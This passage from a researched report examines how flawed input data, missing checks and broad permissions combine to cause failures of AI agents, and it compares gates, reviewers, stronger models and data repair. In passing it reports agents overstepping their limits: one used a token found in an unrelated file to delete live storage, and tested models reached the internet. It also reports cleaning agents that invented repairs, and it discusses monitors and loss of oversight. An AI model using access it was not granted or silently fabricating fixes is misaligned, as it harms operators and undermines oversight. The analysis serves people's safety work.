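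Winks describes two failures of deployed agents without naming the organisations. In one, a financial firm lost $2 million after an agent combined records from two systems that wrote customers' names differently, such as "J. Smith" and "John A. Smith". This explanation is incomplete because the agent reportedly matched records by customer number, which a difference in names should not affect. In the other, an agent overstated revenue by 18% in a report to a company's board because it used a definition that predated a change to the financial calendar. This is plausible because agents depend heavily on shared definitions, but nobody outside the company can check it.

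Engineers have studied outages in older machine-learning systems more carefully than failures in AI agents. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, classified outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running a program across many computers. This is a reason not to assume that an AI system's failures come from whatever distinguishes it from other software, though the study did not measure how often data defects cause failures in agents.

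A useful rate also needs a count of the cases that went well. Anthropic's first search comes close to providing one. It covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, Anthropic reported in July, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the models in these runs were instructed to break into computers and ran without the usual safeguards.

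### Why it is hard to name one cause

Most of these failures combined a flaw in the information, a missing check and the power to act on the result:

| Failure | Flaw in the information | Missing check | Power to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Yearly income without dates | Other evidence of fortnightly earnings | Software could raise debts |
| MiDAS | Not established | Staff review of fraud findings | Software could find people guilty of fraud |
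| Minab | Label at least nine years old | Comparison with current images | Officers could set a target from the label |
| PocketOS | Same name for test and live storage | Confirmation before deletion | Token allowed any operation |
| Anthropic's tests | False statement about internet access | Test of the connection | Open internet, no usual safeguards |

In several rows, fixing any one of the three might have prevented the harm. An investigator who looks for a single root cause therefore has to choose, and the choice can determine the statistics. Suppose a purchasing agent takes 10,000 actions a month. Of these, 2% rely on a data defect, existing checks miss 30% of those, and the agent has enough permissions to do serious harm in 10% of the cases they miss. The expected number of serious incidents is

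10,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 6

All six incidents involve a data defect, so researchers would attribute 100% of them to data if they counted every contributing cause, but none if they blamed permissions whenever those were too broad.

The contributions of the three factors also cannot be added together. Halving the number of defects would prevent three of the six incidents, and so would halving the share that checks miss or the share in which the agent has dangerous permissions. Those separate reductions total nine incidents, but making all three changes together would prevent 5.25.

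Those who assign causes often have a stake in the answer. Palantir has an interest in blaming the intelligence and Atlan in blaming the data, while Crane stresses the hosting company's missing safeguards. They could all be right, since a failure can have several necessary causes. Anthropic's revised findings are more convincing than most because they made its own models look worse.

Rerunning an agent with one input changed, as Anthropic did, is the most direct way to separate the causes, but it requires a record of exactly what the agent read at the time. Suppose a purchasing agent orders the wrong quantity because a price in its table is wrong. Someone will probably have corrected the price before an investigation begins. If the table stores only current prices, the investigator will find no sign of the error and may blame the model.

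## Is the remedy a stronger model, a check before action, or cleaner data?

A stronger model helps when the agent has access to evidence of the defect in the data. When it doesn't, a check before action can stop the agent, but only if someone recorded the date, source or unit that the check uses. If nobody did, someone has to correct the data at the source or compare them with the real world.

### Four models and a wrong price

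Besanson tested whether more capable models are less likely to act on bad data. In a textbook exercise called the newsvendor problem, the agent had to decide how much stock to order before knowing demand. Ordering too much wastes money and ordering too little loses sales, so the best quantity depends on the unit price. Besanson corrupted the price in ways that left it looking normal, such as by using an outdated one.

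The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The most expensive cost about 15 times as much to run as the cheapest. Corrupted prices led to a materially wrong order 60% of the time with Haiku and 62% with Fable, a difference that could easily be chance. No model explicitly flagged a data problem, and the models expressed doubt no more often about corrupted prices than about correct ones.

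The experiment could hardly have turned out differently, because the agents saw the price but not its date or source and so had no information to tell a current price from an old one. Besanson also calculated how often a perfect optimiser would order wrongly if it believed every price. The calculation does not depend on the model's ability, yet its predictions were within 1.5 percentage points of the agents' actual error rates on average.

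Greater skill at the task made the agent more vulnerable to out-of-date prices. In a pilot with Sonnet 5, an agent with simple instructions barely adjusted its orders to the price, so out-of-date prices never led to a materially wrong order. But its orders cost $2,520 more than the optimiser's even when prices were correct. Besanson then gave the same model an explicit rule for working out the best quantity. Its orders now followed the price closely, and 42% of out-of-date prices led to a wrong order, compared with 43% for the optimiser. Besanson calls the first agent's immunity an "incompetence shield". The extra skill came from the instructions, but a stronger model that worked out the rule for itself would presumably be vulnerable too.

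Many of these wrong orders may have cost little. Suppose each seal earns a company $10 if someone uses it and nothing if it is left over, and weekly demand averages 100 seals with a standard deviation of 20. The best order is large enough to meet demand with probability

(value − price) / value

At a price of $4, this is 60%, so the right order is about 105 seals. If the price has risen to $5, it is 50%, and the right order is 100 seals. An agent that still uses the old price orders five seals too many, which reduces the average profit of $420 by about $2.50. Besanson counted an order as materially wrong if it raised costs by at least 0.5%. With the strictest threshold in a later calculation, the share of wrong orders fell from about 62% to 33%.

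### What Besanson's gate caught

The gate checks whether each record is recent enough, has a known origin, is the only current version, agrees with other sources, fits the schema and has all its required fields. If a record fails, the gate leaves the source unchanged but can block the action, escalate it, reduce what the agent may do alone, or replace the value with a trusted one from a separate store.

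Besanson compared the gate with a checker that saw only the payload. The table shows how many cases each one detected out of 100 for each kind of corruption.

| Defect | Payload-only checker | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-date record | 0 | 100 |
| Schema drift | 0 | 100 |
| Missing required field | 72 | 100 |
| Superseded record | 100 | 100 |
| Contradiction between sources | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicate suppliers with conflicting terms | 0 | 0 |
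| Changed unit | 0 | 0 |
| Plausible outlier | 0 | 0 |

The gate caught every case of the defects its rules covered and none of the others. It had no rule for units or outliers. It missed the duplicate suppliers because their records had different identifiers and the gate did not compare them. When Besanson degraded the metadata, detection of the defects the gate covered fell from 83% to 67%, and the gate could not detect out-of-date prices without their dates.

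Besanson derives an upper limit on the share of actions that are wrong because of bad data:

wrong actions ≤ defect rate × conversion × (1 − detection × repair)

Conversion is the share of defects that lead to a wrong action if nothing intervenes. Detection is the share of defects the gate flags, and repair is the share of flagged defects it successfully replaces. Suppose 5% of orders rely on defective data and conversion is 60%. Without a gate, at most 3% of orders, or 300 in 10,000, are wrong. A gate that detects 62% of defects and repairs 90% of those lowers that maximum to about 133. A stronger model cannot improve detection if it has no evidence of the defect, and it may increase conversion by following the bad data more closely.

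An average detection rate doesn't show which defects get through, and one of Besanson's main predictions failed for this reason. Besanson predicted before the experiment that the gate would recover at least 80% of the money lost across all the defects, but it recovered −4%, or effectively nothing. Changed units caused 83% of the recoverable loss, and the gate had no rule for them. Without them, recovery would have been 62%.

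Besanson also predicted that the gate would beat the alternatives on both losses and false alarms. This prediction failed partly because no method blocked a good order, so there were no false alarms to compare. The average remaining loss was $294 with the gate and $311 with the payload-only checker, and the uncertainty around both figures was far larger than the gap. The benefit for out-of-date prices is also less clear than the detection rate suggests. The gate cut the average loss they caused from $134 to about zero, but the 95% interval for the $134 ran from −$32 to $305, so these prices may have cost little even without the gate.

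The evidence that the gate intervened in the right places is better. In one analysis, the gate recovered 27% of the losses, while a policy that intervened equally often but at random recovered 16%.

These results come from one author, one ordering task, one vendor's models and defects that Besanson injected. A second example, about which customers should receive a promotion, was calculated without running live agents. The gate recovered the whole loss in that example, but its existing rules suited all six defects. The experiment's upstream-cleaning method restored correct values from the answer key, so the experiment cannot show whether real cleaning works better than a gate.

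### Facts a model cannot reconstruct

Zhang makes the general version of this argument. A better model can read an interface more carefully, but it cannot supply a fact that the data system never reported. In the earlier example of the linked accounts, the database returned 100 rows and a total of 343. Zhang would let an agent state something about the full result only if it is true of every possible result that fits those facts:

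- "There are 343 accounts" passes, and "there are 100 accounts" fails.
- If 12 of the 100 rows meet a further condition, the full count is anywhere from 12 to 255, because all or none of the 243 missing rows might meet it.
- If none of the 100 rows is in Ohio, the agent still cannot say that no linked account is in Ohio.
- If the database had not reported the total, the agent could say only that there are at least 100 accounts.

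A good model could work all this out when it has the total, and so could a few lines of code.

Zhang separates missing facts from two other design faults. In the first, the system records a fact but nothing forces the agent to use it, and a gate fixes that. In the second, the model does work that code does more reliably, such as counting or applying rules in order. Zhang cites a study in which most of the agents' wrong actions followed a correct reading of the facts. When the facts fully determined the right action, letting code choose it closed a gap of about 20 percentage points. The study did not cover database agents, but it suggests that accurate data and careful reading are not always enough.

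Zhang's paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) reports a relevant one, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave advice in 69 cases where an official US weather alert was active. Without access to the alerts, the model wrongly suggested in 37.7% of cases that conditions were calm or that there was no immediate threat. With the alerts, it never did. Instructing the model to disclose that it could not see live alerts did not help. The rate was then 44.9%, though the difference could be due to chance.

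Fadurudeen built the assistant and also labelled its answers. Changing the categories after a first round of labelling lowered the complete system's rate of false reassurance from 9.1% to zero. The exact figures are open to question, but the difference between results with and without the alerts is large.

### Agents that can look for evidence

Besanson's agents had no way to check how old a price was. Many real agents can read a "last updated" column, open a supplier's website or find a recent invoice. A stronger model may help these agents because it may be more likely to check.

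The evidence that a stronger model would help is mixed. In the airline test described earlier, one model always reread the booking and another never did, so the choice of model can matter a great deal. But some agents overlooked a date that was in the tool's reply, and models that reason at length do not reliably notice more faults. A direct test would be to give Besanson's agents a tool that returns the date of each price, then count how often each model uses it.

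If the check is as simple as comparing two dates, a company has little reason to leave it to the model, since a rule that runs before the agent acts will make the comparison every time. A capable agent is more useful for evidence that no rule covers, such as an email in which a supplier mentions that prices no longer include delivery.

Training can also help agents cope better with faults. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with simulated users who were vague or changed their minds, and with tool replies that were wrong, cut short, padded or replaced by errors. At most half of the practice attempts contained such noise. They made the noise harder to handle only when it was lowering the model's success rate by less than five percentage points. The table shows the larger model's success rate on retail tasks.

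| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 31.1% | 49.1% |
| Ordinary practice | 37.7% | 58.6% |
| Practice with noise | 43.2% | 60.3% |

Adding noise to every practice attempt backfired. The smaller model then succeeded on 13.3% of delivery tasks with noise, compared with 16.0% after practice without noise.

Chen and colleagues measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they noticed faults. On noisy retail tasks, the smaller model made fewer tool calls after training (11.4 instead of 13.9), which could mean fewer pointless calls or fewer useful checks. The test also used kinds of noise similar to those in training. The results show that training helps agents work around faults when the task is still solvable, but not that it helps with an old price with no date.

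### Six checks on a price table

Data usually reach an agent through a pipeline, a chain of programs that copies, combines and reformats them. Checks can run at each stage or just before the agent acts. A purchasing company might check its price table as follows.

A schema check comes first because it takes little compute and is rarely wrong. It rejects a price that contains letters or a column with an unexpected name, but it accepts any valid number, including a wrong one.

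A completeness check counts blank fields and rows. If a table had 5,000 prices yesterday and has 250 today, the pipeline should stop. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes software that checks for sudden drops or jumps in the number of rows and sudden increases in blanks. The software uses fixed rules instead of calls to a language model, so it adds little overhead. It can catch a filter that deletes 95% of the rows without raising an error.

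Counting rows does not reveal missing values that have been replaced with false ones. In one of Besanson's runs, a spending limit cut off access to the model, and the software recorded the failed calls as zeros. All 96 expected results were present, but the recovery figure calculated from them made no sense. Besanson found the fault during verification and changed the software to stop when a call fails.

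A freshness check compares the age of a price with a limit, such as 30 days. It needs the date when someone last confirmed the price. If it uses the date when a program last copied the file, a four-month-old price looks new after each copy.

A cross-source comparison checks a fact against a second source. The company might accept a price if it is within 5% of the price on the latest invoice. The two sources have to be independent. The software also has to identify which records describe the same supplier, and Besanson's gate failed at this step on duplicates.

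A distribution test asks whether today's values are unusual compared with past ones. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, give a simple version that accepts values in the range

average of the last 7 days ± z × their standard deviation

where z sets how strict the test is. Suppose a warehouse's daily stock count averages 400 with a standard deviation of 10, and z is 3. The test accepts anything from 370 to 430. If the warehouse starts counting in boxes of ten, the count drops to 40 and the test raises an alarm. So a gate can detect some changes of unit, although Besanson's did not.

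The same test would probably accept the wrong count the next day, so the first alarm may be the only one. By then the last seven days include a 40, which lowers the average to about 349 and raises the standard deviation to more than 120, so another 40 is within the range. The software should keep a suspicious value out of the average until someone has explained it.

A provenance check examines a record's source and type. All ten tsunami warnings in Fadurudeen's first dataset turned out to be tests of the warning system. Their status field identified them as tests, but the program had not read it. Provenance also helps after someone corrects a source. In Zhang's example, someone corrects the account data on 10 March, and the system checks its records for answers that relied on the old data and marks those answers as possibly out of date. Zhang recommends a third label for answers whose inputs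 nobody recorded, so the system does not treat them as current by default.

### Checking the analysis as well as the data

An agent can still misuse data that passes all six checks. In one example from *Fail Loudly*, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the database returned all 25 possible pairs in a tidy table, with no error message.

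The paper's system makes the agent state each operation and its inputs in a fixed form, then checks that statement against the data the software has read. It rejects the merge above and prompts for how the rows match. If the agent filters a column for "United States" when the column uses "USA", the system rejects the filter and lists the values that exist. It rejects a filter this way only after reading every value in the column, because a value missing from a short preview might appear further down.

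The researchers compared this system with DS-STAR, an established agent that checks its plans repeatedly, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks:

| Agent | Silent errors | No result delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DS-STAR | 405 | 84 |
| New system | 289 | 24 |

Switching off the checks raised the new system's silent errors from 289 to 377. Removing the step that gathers evidence from the files raised them to 409, so the checks depended on examining the data first. The checks worked best on operations such as merging tables, where errors fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results. Errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect a nonsensical merge more easily than it can detect that the agent has opened the wrong table.

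A stronger model helped too. The researchers ran several agent designs with different models on KramaBench, a set of 104 tasks that involve finding and combining files:

| Agent design | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of the other designs | 0.359 | 0.610 |
| New system | 0.460 | 0.738 |

Upgrading the model raised the score more than changing the design did, and doing both raised it most. These tasks mostly test an agent's choices, and the files contain the evidence for the right choice. That may be why the stronger model helped so much here but made no difference in Besanson's experiment.

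Checking only the answers can also miss bad analysis. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 100 database questions under three sets of instructions. Between 46% and 59% of its correct answers came from queries that failed a check of the computation. That is only 11 to 13 answers per set of instructions, but a query that gets the right answer by luck may give a wrong one when the data change.

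### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Shankar and colleagues report that Meta encouraged engineers to set alerts on the data used to retrain its prediction models. An alert notified an engineer when the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%. The alerts produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced them. Some engineers got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

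False alarms add up when a company tests many columns. With only seven days of history and z set to 3, an ordinary day's value falls outside the accepted range about 3% of the time, even if the values follow a normal distribution. A company that tests 500 columns would therefore get about 15 false alarms a day. A much longer history would reduce this to one or two a day, as long as the columns had no weekly or seasonal pattern.

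Most business data do have such patterns. Orders fall at weekends and rise before holidays, so a test that compares Monday with Sunday will raise an alarm every week. Shankar and colleagues' method compares each day with many individual past days, including the same day of the week. It also groups columns that tend to move together. On data from Instagram, it improved precision (the share of alarms that were real) by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier method. Most alarms could still be false, though. If one in ten was real before, about one in five would be real afterwards.

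Meta's engineers wanted to know whether a day's data were bad enough to harm a model trained on them. Such models can tolerate some errors, but an agent may act on a single bad row. Checking the average of 5,000 prices will not reveal that one of them is wrong, while checking every price will produce far more false alarms.

A freshness limit also causes false alarms. Suppose a supplier changes each price once a year on average, at random times. The chance that a price has changed is about 8% after 30 days and 28% after 120 days. If a check stops every 120-day-old price, 72% of the prices it stops are still correct. A shorter limit catches more changed prices but stops even more correct ones. A company could avoid some of these false alarms by setting longer limits for goods whose prices rarely change, or by having software automatically retrieve the current price from the supplier.

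Medical alarms show a similar trade-off. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that 25% of a system's weaker alerts and 66% of its stronger ones were correct, so showing only the strongest would spare staff many interruptions but miss some real problems. The study used past records and did not measure how staff would have responded.

Even with better data, an agent can raise false alarms if its instructions don't cover normal days. Fadurudeen also tested 32 cases with no active weather alert. With the alert feed and neutral instructions, the model raised some level of alarm in 87.5% of them, but it raised none with the assistant's full instructions. Part of the difference came from one sentence telling the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency.

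### When agents clean the data

Companies could also use AI agents to repair records before other agents read them. *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2025) tested four models on datasets with planted errors. The models could often fix values that looked wrong within a single row, but they struggled with patterns across many rows. In a table of hotel bookings, the researchers added 10 to one column for every 2016 booking, and no model detected the change. Two data scientists who had an hour with the same table also failed to improve it.

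Some of the repairs were guesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified implausibly high fish consumption in landlocked countries such as Nepal, but then multiplied the figures by 0.3 for no good reason. The researchers had also deleted the country from many bookings by Portuguese guests. In almost every run, the models filled the blanks with "Other", although Portugal was the most common country in the rest of the data.

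Those models are old, but *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim, 2026) found similar problems in somewhat newer ones. The researchers planted five errors in 100 records of emergency calls and tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, alone and as teams of five specialised agents.

All the models noticed a blank in a column where every other value was 1, but none filled it correctly when working alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered "Unknown". Only GPT-5 fixed a conflict between two timestamps without a hint, and no model repaired a stray comma that had pushed values into the wrong columns. Dividing the work among several agents made it easier to see where a repair had failed, but it did not supply the missing evidence. It did help once, when the quality-control agent caught that Claude had deleted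 a whole row because of a malformed postcode. The study included only one example of each error, so it can show how repairs go wrong but not how often.

A wrong repair can be worse than no repair because it replaces a visible defect with a plausible value. Suppose 100 orders have a blank minimum quantity. The purchasing agent escalates 90 of them and acts on the other ten, and 60% of those actions are wrong, which makes six silent errors. Now suppose a cleaning agent first fills all 100 blanks and gets 80 right. The purchasing agent sees complete records and escalates nothing. It acts on 20 wrong values, and if 60% of those actions are wrong, there are 12 silent errors. Reviewers have 90 fewer cases, but there are twice as many silent errors. In this example, the cleaning agent must fill at least 90% of the blanks correctly to avoid adding silent errors.

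A company can reduce this risk by keeping the original value and labelling the new one as an estimate. Kashireddy and colleagues had their repair agent work on a copy and log every change, and Besanson's gate also leaves the source unchanged. If the purchasing agent reads "minimum order: 50 (estimated)", it can still ask a person before placing a large order.

### What each remedy catches and costs

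The table compares the remedies on five problems. It is partly a judgement, since no experiment has tested all of them side by side.

| Problem | Stronger model | Gate | Human reviewer | Repair at source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank minimum order | Sometimes asks | Catches it | Can call the supplier | Fixes it |
| Old price with a date | Catches it if it checks the date | Catches it | Catches it if the date is on the screen | Fixes it |
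| Old price without a date | Needs another source | Can only block all undated prices | Needs another source | Fixes it |
| Warehouse changes its unit | Needs other evidence | Catches sudden jumps | May notice an odd quantity | Fixes it if the warehouse reports the change |
| Agent uses the wrong table | Does it less often | Catches some cases | Needs to see the query | No effect |

Human review is the most flexible remedy, but the time it takes grows with every order. Suppose a change of unit affects 200 orders in a day and each takes eight minutes to review. Checking them all takes almost 27 hours, and the reviewers may still approve them if they see the same wrong stock count as the agent. A gate that detects the sudden drop in the count can pause all 200 orders, and one person can then resolve the problem with a half-hour call to the warehouse. If the gate also produces 27 false alarms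 that month and each takes 20 minutes, the total is nine and a half hours. Recording the unit with every count would take some one-time programming, and software could then convert the counts without human help.

Gates also have less obvious drawbacks. Zhang notes that keeping old versions of data takes storage, that finding an exact total can take as much work as the query itself, and that strict gates make the agent answer fewer requests. Someone also has to update the rules when the business changes. Fixing data at the source avoids most of these problems, but the buyer may be unable to change a supplier's records, and the supplier may have no reason to fix them quickly.

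Many shared designs for automated systems don't include a gate or a reviewer. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool that lets people connect language models to email, databases and other services. In 26.5% of them, the model's output could trigger an outside action with no detectable human approval or other control step in between. Only 2.8% had a person approve the output first. Companies may add such steps when they adapt a template, so these figures don't necessarily describe the systems they run.

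A gate and repair at source can address the same defects, so their benefits do not simply add up. Suppose 500 of 10,000 orders rely on a defect, and a gate can detect and resolve 310 of these. If 60% of the other 190 lead to a wrong order, there are 114 silent errors. If the company has the budget to repair 190 defects at source, repairing the ones the gate misses would prevent all 114 errors, while repairing ones it already catches would only reduce the gate's workload. The missed defects are harder to find because they never appear in the gate's log, so the company has to compare a sample of finished orders with invoices, deliveries and stock on the shelves.

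## Is investment in data pipelines a neglected way to keep oversight workable?

A company that wants people to stay in control of its agents can spend money on the data the agents read, on gates, on reviewers or on better models. Spending more on data makes sense only if it reduces errors or reviewers' work, if companies underfund data now, and if the next dollar achieves more there than elsewhere.

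Better data help with some defects, as the studies of the repaired tables and the eye clinic's photographs showed. Neither study measured how often an agent asks for help, so the benefit to people who oversee agents is still an inference.

### Data cascades

The best-known evidence that organisations undervalue data work predates today's agents. In 2020, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and East and West Africa who were building AI for fields such as health care and wildlife conservation. Their paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), introduced the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem causes growing harm later on. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

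| Cause of a cascade | Practitioners affected |
| --- | --- |
| Changes in the physical world, such as wind moving a camera | 54.7% |
| Too little knowledge of the field, such as medicine | 43.4% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% |
| Poor documentation | 20.8% |

One robotics team lost four months of medical data because metadata were missing and collaborators changed the schema without understanding it. Cascades of data problems that began with physical changes took up to two or three years to appear.

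Practitioners said that new models led to publications and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded. Data collectors also had little reason to take care. A health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of data quality, and eventually lost motivation for the data work. Sambasivan and colleagues recommend that employers count data maintenance towards promotion and that conferences require authors to document their datasets.

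These were mostly problems with building predictive models, and the percentages come from the participants' own accounts. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that researchers and practitioners had gradually begun to give data more attention. The survey is also about building models, so neither source shows whether companies neglect the records that agents read.

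Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, come closer. They interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Teams looked after individual sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Nobody was responsible for the context and memory that agents build up as they work, either. One coding agent responded strangely until someone cleared its memory and reloaded the code. Nine of the 16 participants worked on cars and other safety-critical AI, and only three discussed agents' memory in depth.

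Divided responsibility can lead to underinvestment even if everyone acts sensibly. Suppose adding a confirmation date to every price would cost $6,000 and save five departments $2,000 each. The company would gain $4,000 overall, but no department would pay for the work on its own.

### Budgets and vendor surveys

Companies that sell data products often publish surveys that present data as the main obstacle to AI. Denodo, which sells data-management software, surveyed 850 executives and found that 67% of organisations struggled with security and access controls for AI data (Martin, 2026, *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds*). That figure is about who can see the data, not whether the data are correct.

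Free Press Journal's *69% Of Indian Businesses Plan To Increase AI Spending* covers a report by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells business data. Only 3% of the Indian businesses had "fully AI-ready" data, although 69% planned to spend more on AI. The gap suggests neglect but may overstate it, because few companies would call any of their data fully ready and Dun & Bradstreet benefits from a low figure.

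Other surveys point to additional causes. In one, more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals (Hale, 2026, *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*). In another, budget was the biggest barrier to expanding AI, but most bosses thought more money alone would not solve the problem (Hale, 2026, *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier*). The latter article names data and misaligned priorities as the biggest problems.

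Executives evidently know that data are a problem, but the surveys show little about how much companies already spend on data or what more spending would achieve. A company can spend heavily on storing and moving its data and still not record when someone last confirmed a price. Companies seem most likely to neglect tasks like recording that date, which cost little but are no one's responsibility.

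### Little attention from safety researchers

AI safety researchers seldom discuss the quality of the data that agents read. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 on AI safety. Of these, 113 were mainly about scalable oversight, and only 0.8% drew on evidence from deployed systems. None of its 19 safety topics covers the data that a system reads in operation.

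The classification partly explains this absence, because Silva and Oduro put research on the reliability of deployed models in a separate class. They also left out database conferences, where researchers publish much of the work on data cleaning.

Policy documents show a similar gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight, but none is about the quality of agents' input data.

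The subject would still fit the UK AI Security Institute's description of scalable oversight, which includes tasks where cost or time limits human evaluation. Data managers already know how to fix records, but they have little reason to measure whether doing so helps reviewers catch more misbehaviour.

### The case for investing

Repairing a data source can help every agent and reviewer that uses it. If a company adds the date each price was confirmed to its price table, the purchasing agent, a budgeting agent and the buyer who checks their work can all use that information. An extra reviewer helps only with the orders they read. Sceptics can reply that a bad repair also affects all of them, so the company needs a log of changes and a way to undo them.

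Fewer routine alarms could also leave reviewers more attention for unusual behaviour. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. Reviewers' attention is already scarce at the leading AI companies. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. If half the flags were false alarms with a common cause, removing that cause would double the share people could review, from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000.

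The sceptics' best reply is that bad data may cause few of those flags, because the monitors look for problems in the agents' behaviour. The case for investing in data pipelines is stronger in a purchasing department, where bad records cause many of the escalations.

Knowing where data came from should make reviews quicker. One practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues said "any data without lineage is not trustable", meaning data without a record of its origin and changes. Suppose showing the source and date of each price saves two of the eight minutes a reviewer spends on a case. With 480 escalations a day, that would save 16 hours of work daily.

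More information can also make reviewers worse at checking an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of this kind of checking. People missed small but important errors when they saw a long list of the agent's steps. Designs that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to trust the agent too much. A single date beside a price is easier to use than a long log, so it may avoid these problems.

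### The case against

Clean data don't stop an agent from deceiving its overseers or pursuing the wrong goal, and they don't fix excessive access. An accurate price table would not have stopped the PocketOS agent from using a token it found in an unrelated file. *Loss of oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, argues that people can oversee today's AI partly because of features that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text. If those features disappear, a company might not know what its agents are doing even if its records are perfect.

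Supporters of data work can answer that good records help investigators tell whether an agent misbehaved or was misinformed. That is a reason to keep copies of what the agent read, but not necessarily to clean the data.

Another objection is that the benefit depends on which defects are repaired. In the earlier worked example, repairing visible defects removed almost half of the escalations but only about a ninth of the silent errors. A company that fixes only the defects that are easiest to see could save its reviewers time but leave most of the harm in place. Supporters can reply that the company should first measure which defects cause harm.

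Cleaning data is also expensive, and it never ends, because suppliers keep changing prices and people keep making mistakes. AI has made part of the work cheap. *TabClean* (2026) describes AI agents that write reusable cleaning programs at an average cost of $0.96 per dataset with a mix of models. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average was $11.63, and the results were not the best. People still have to spend time checking the repairs. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of the research, finds that cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against invented repairs and accumulating errors.

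Some data cannot be repaired because nobody ever collected them. One of Gopinath's participants analysed car crashes and found that the most severe ones destroyed the recording equipment. The team had data on thousands of crashes, but not on the 10% that accounted for 95% of fatal accidents.

The best answer to the cost objection is to prevent defects instead of cleaning them up. One practitioner told Sambasivan and colleagues that data collectors became more aware of quality when they saw quality indicators as they worked. An ordering form that requires a unit needs little upkeep, while someone has to repeat a monthly clean-up indefinitely.

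Finally, a company that sees fewer errors may employ fewer reviewers. Suppose its reviewers can handle 600 cases a day and receive 480. After data repairs they receive 269, so the company cuts their capacity to 336 cases a day to keep them as busy as before. The table shows how long they would need to clear 1,000 extra cases caused by a single bad source.

| Situation | Spare capacity per day | Days to clear 1,000 extra cases |
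| --- | --- | --- |
| Before repairs | 120 | 8 |
| After repairs, same reviewers | 331 | 3 |
| After repairs, fewer reviewers | 67 | 15 |

The repairs would make the company much better prepared for a surge if it kept its reviewers, but worse prepared than before if it cut their number in proportion to the work. The reviewers would also get less practice at spotting errors.

Supporters can reply that this is a staffing decision and that a company can set rules for it in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload per reviewer, above which the company must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. A company could also set a minimum number of reviewers based on its worst days.

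### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has separate rules for the data that developers use to build a high-risk AI system and the data that the system reads in use:

- **Article 10** covers training, validation and test data. These must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- **Article 26(4)** covers input data. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must ensure that the input data they control are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose.
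- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they should be aware of automation bias.

Article 26(4) is closest to this report's subject, but unlike Article 10, it does not mention errors or completeness. A regulator might argue that a four-year-old income record is no longer relevant to a loan decision, but the article sets no limit on how old the data may be. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many cases one person may review.

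None of the three articles applies yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

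An agent that orders pump seals is unlikely to count as high-risk, while one that screens job applicants normally would. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, which covers applicants' records but not seal prices.

Some sector regulators asked for good records before AI agents existed. In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the US Food and Drug Administration tells drug makers to keep metadata with their records, noting that the number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles saying that the largest banks should keep the data behind their risk reports accurate, complete and timely. Neither text covers AI agents, but a drug maker or bank that follows the one for its sector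 will already have some of the metadata that a gate needs.

### Comparing the options

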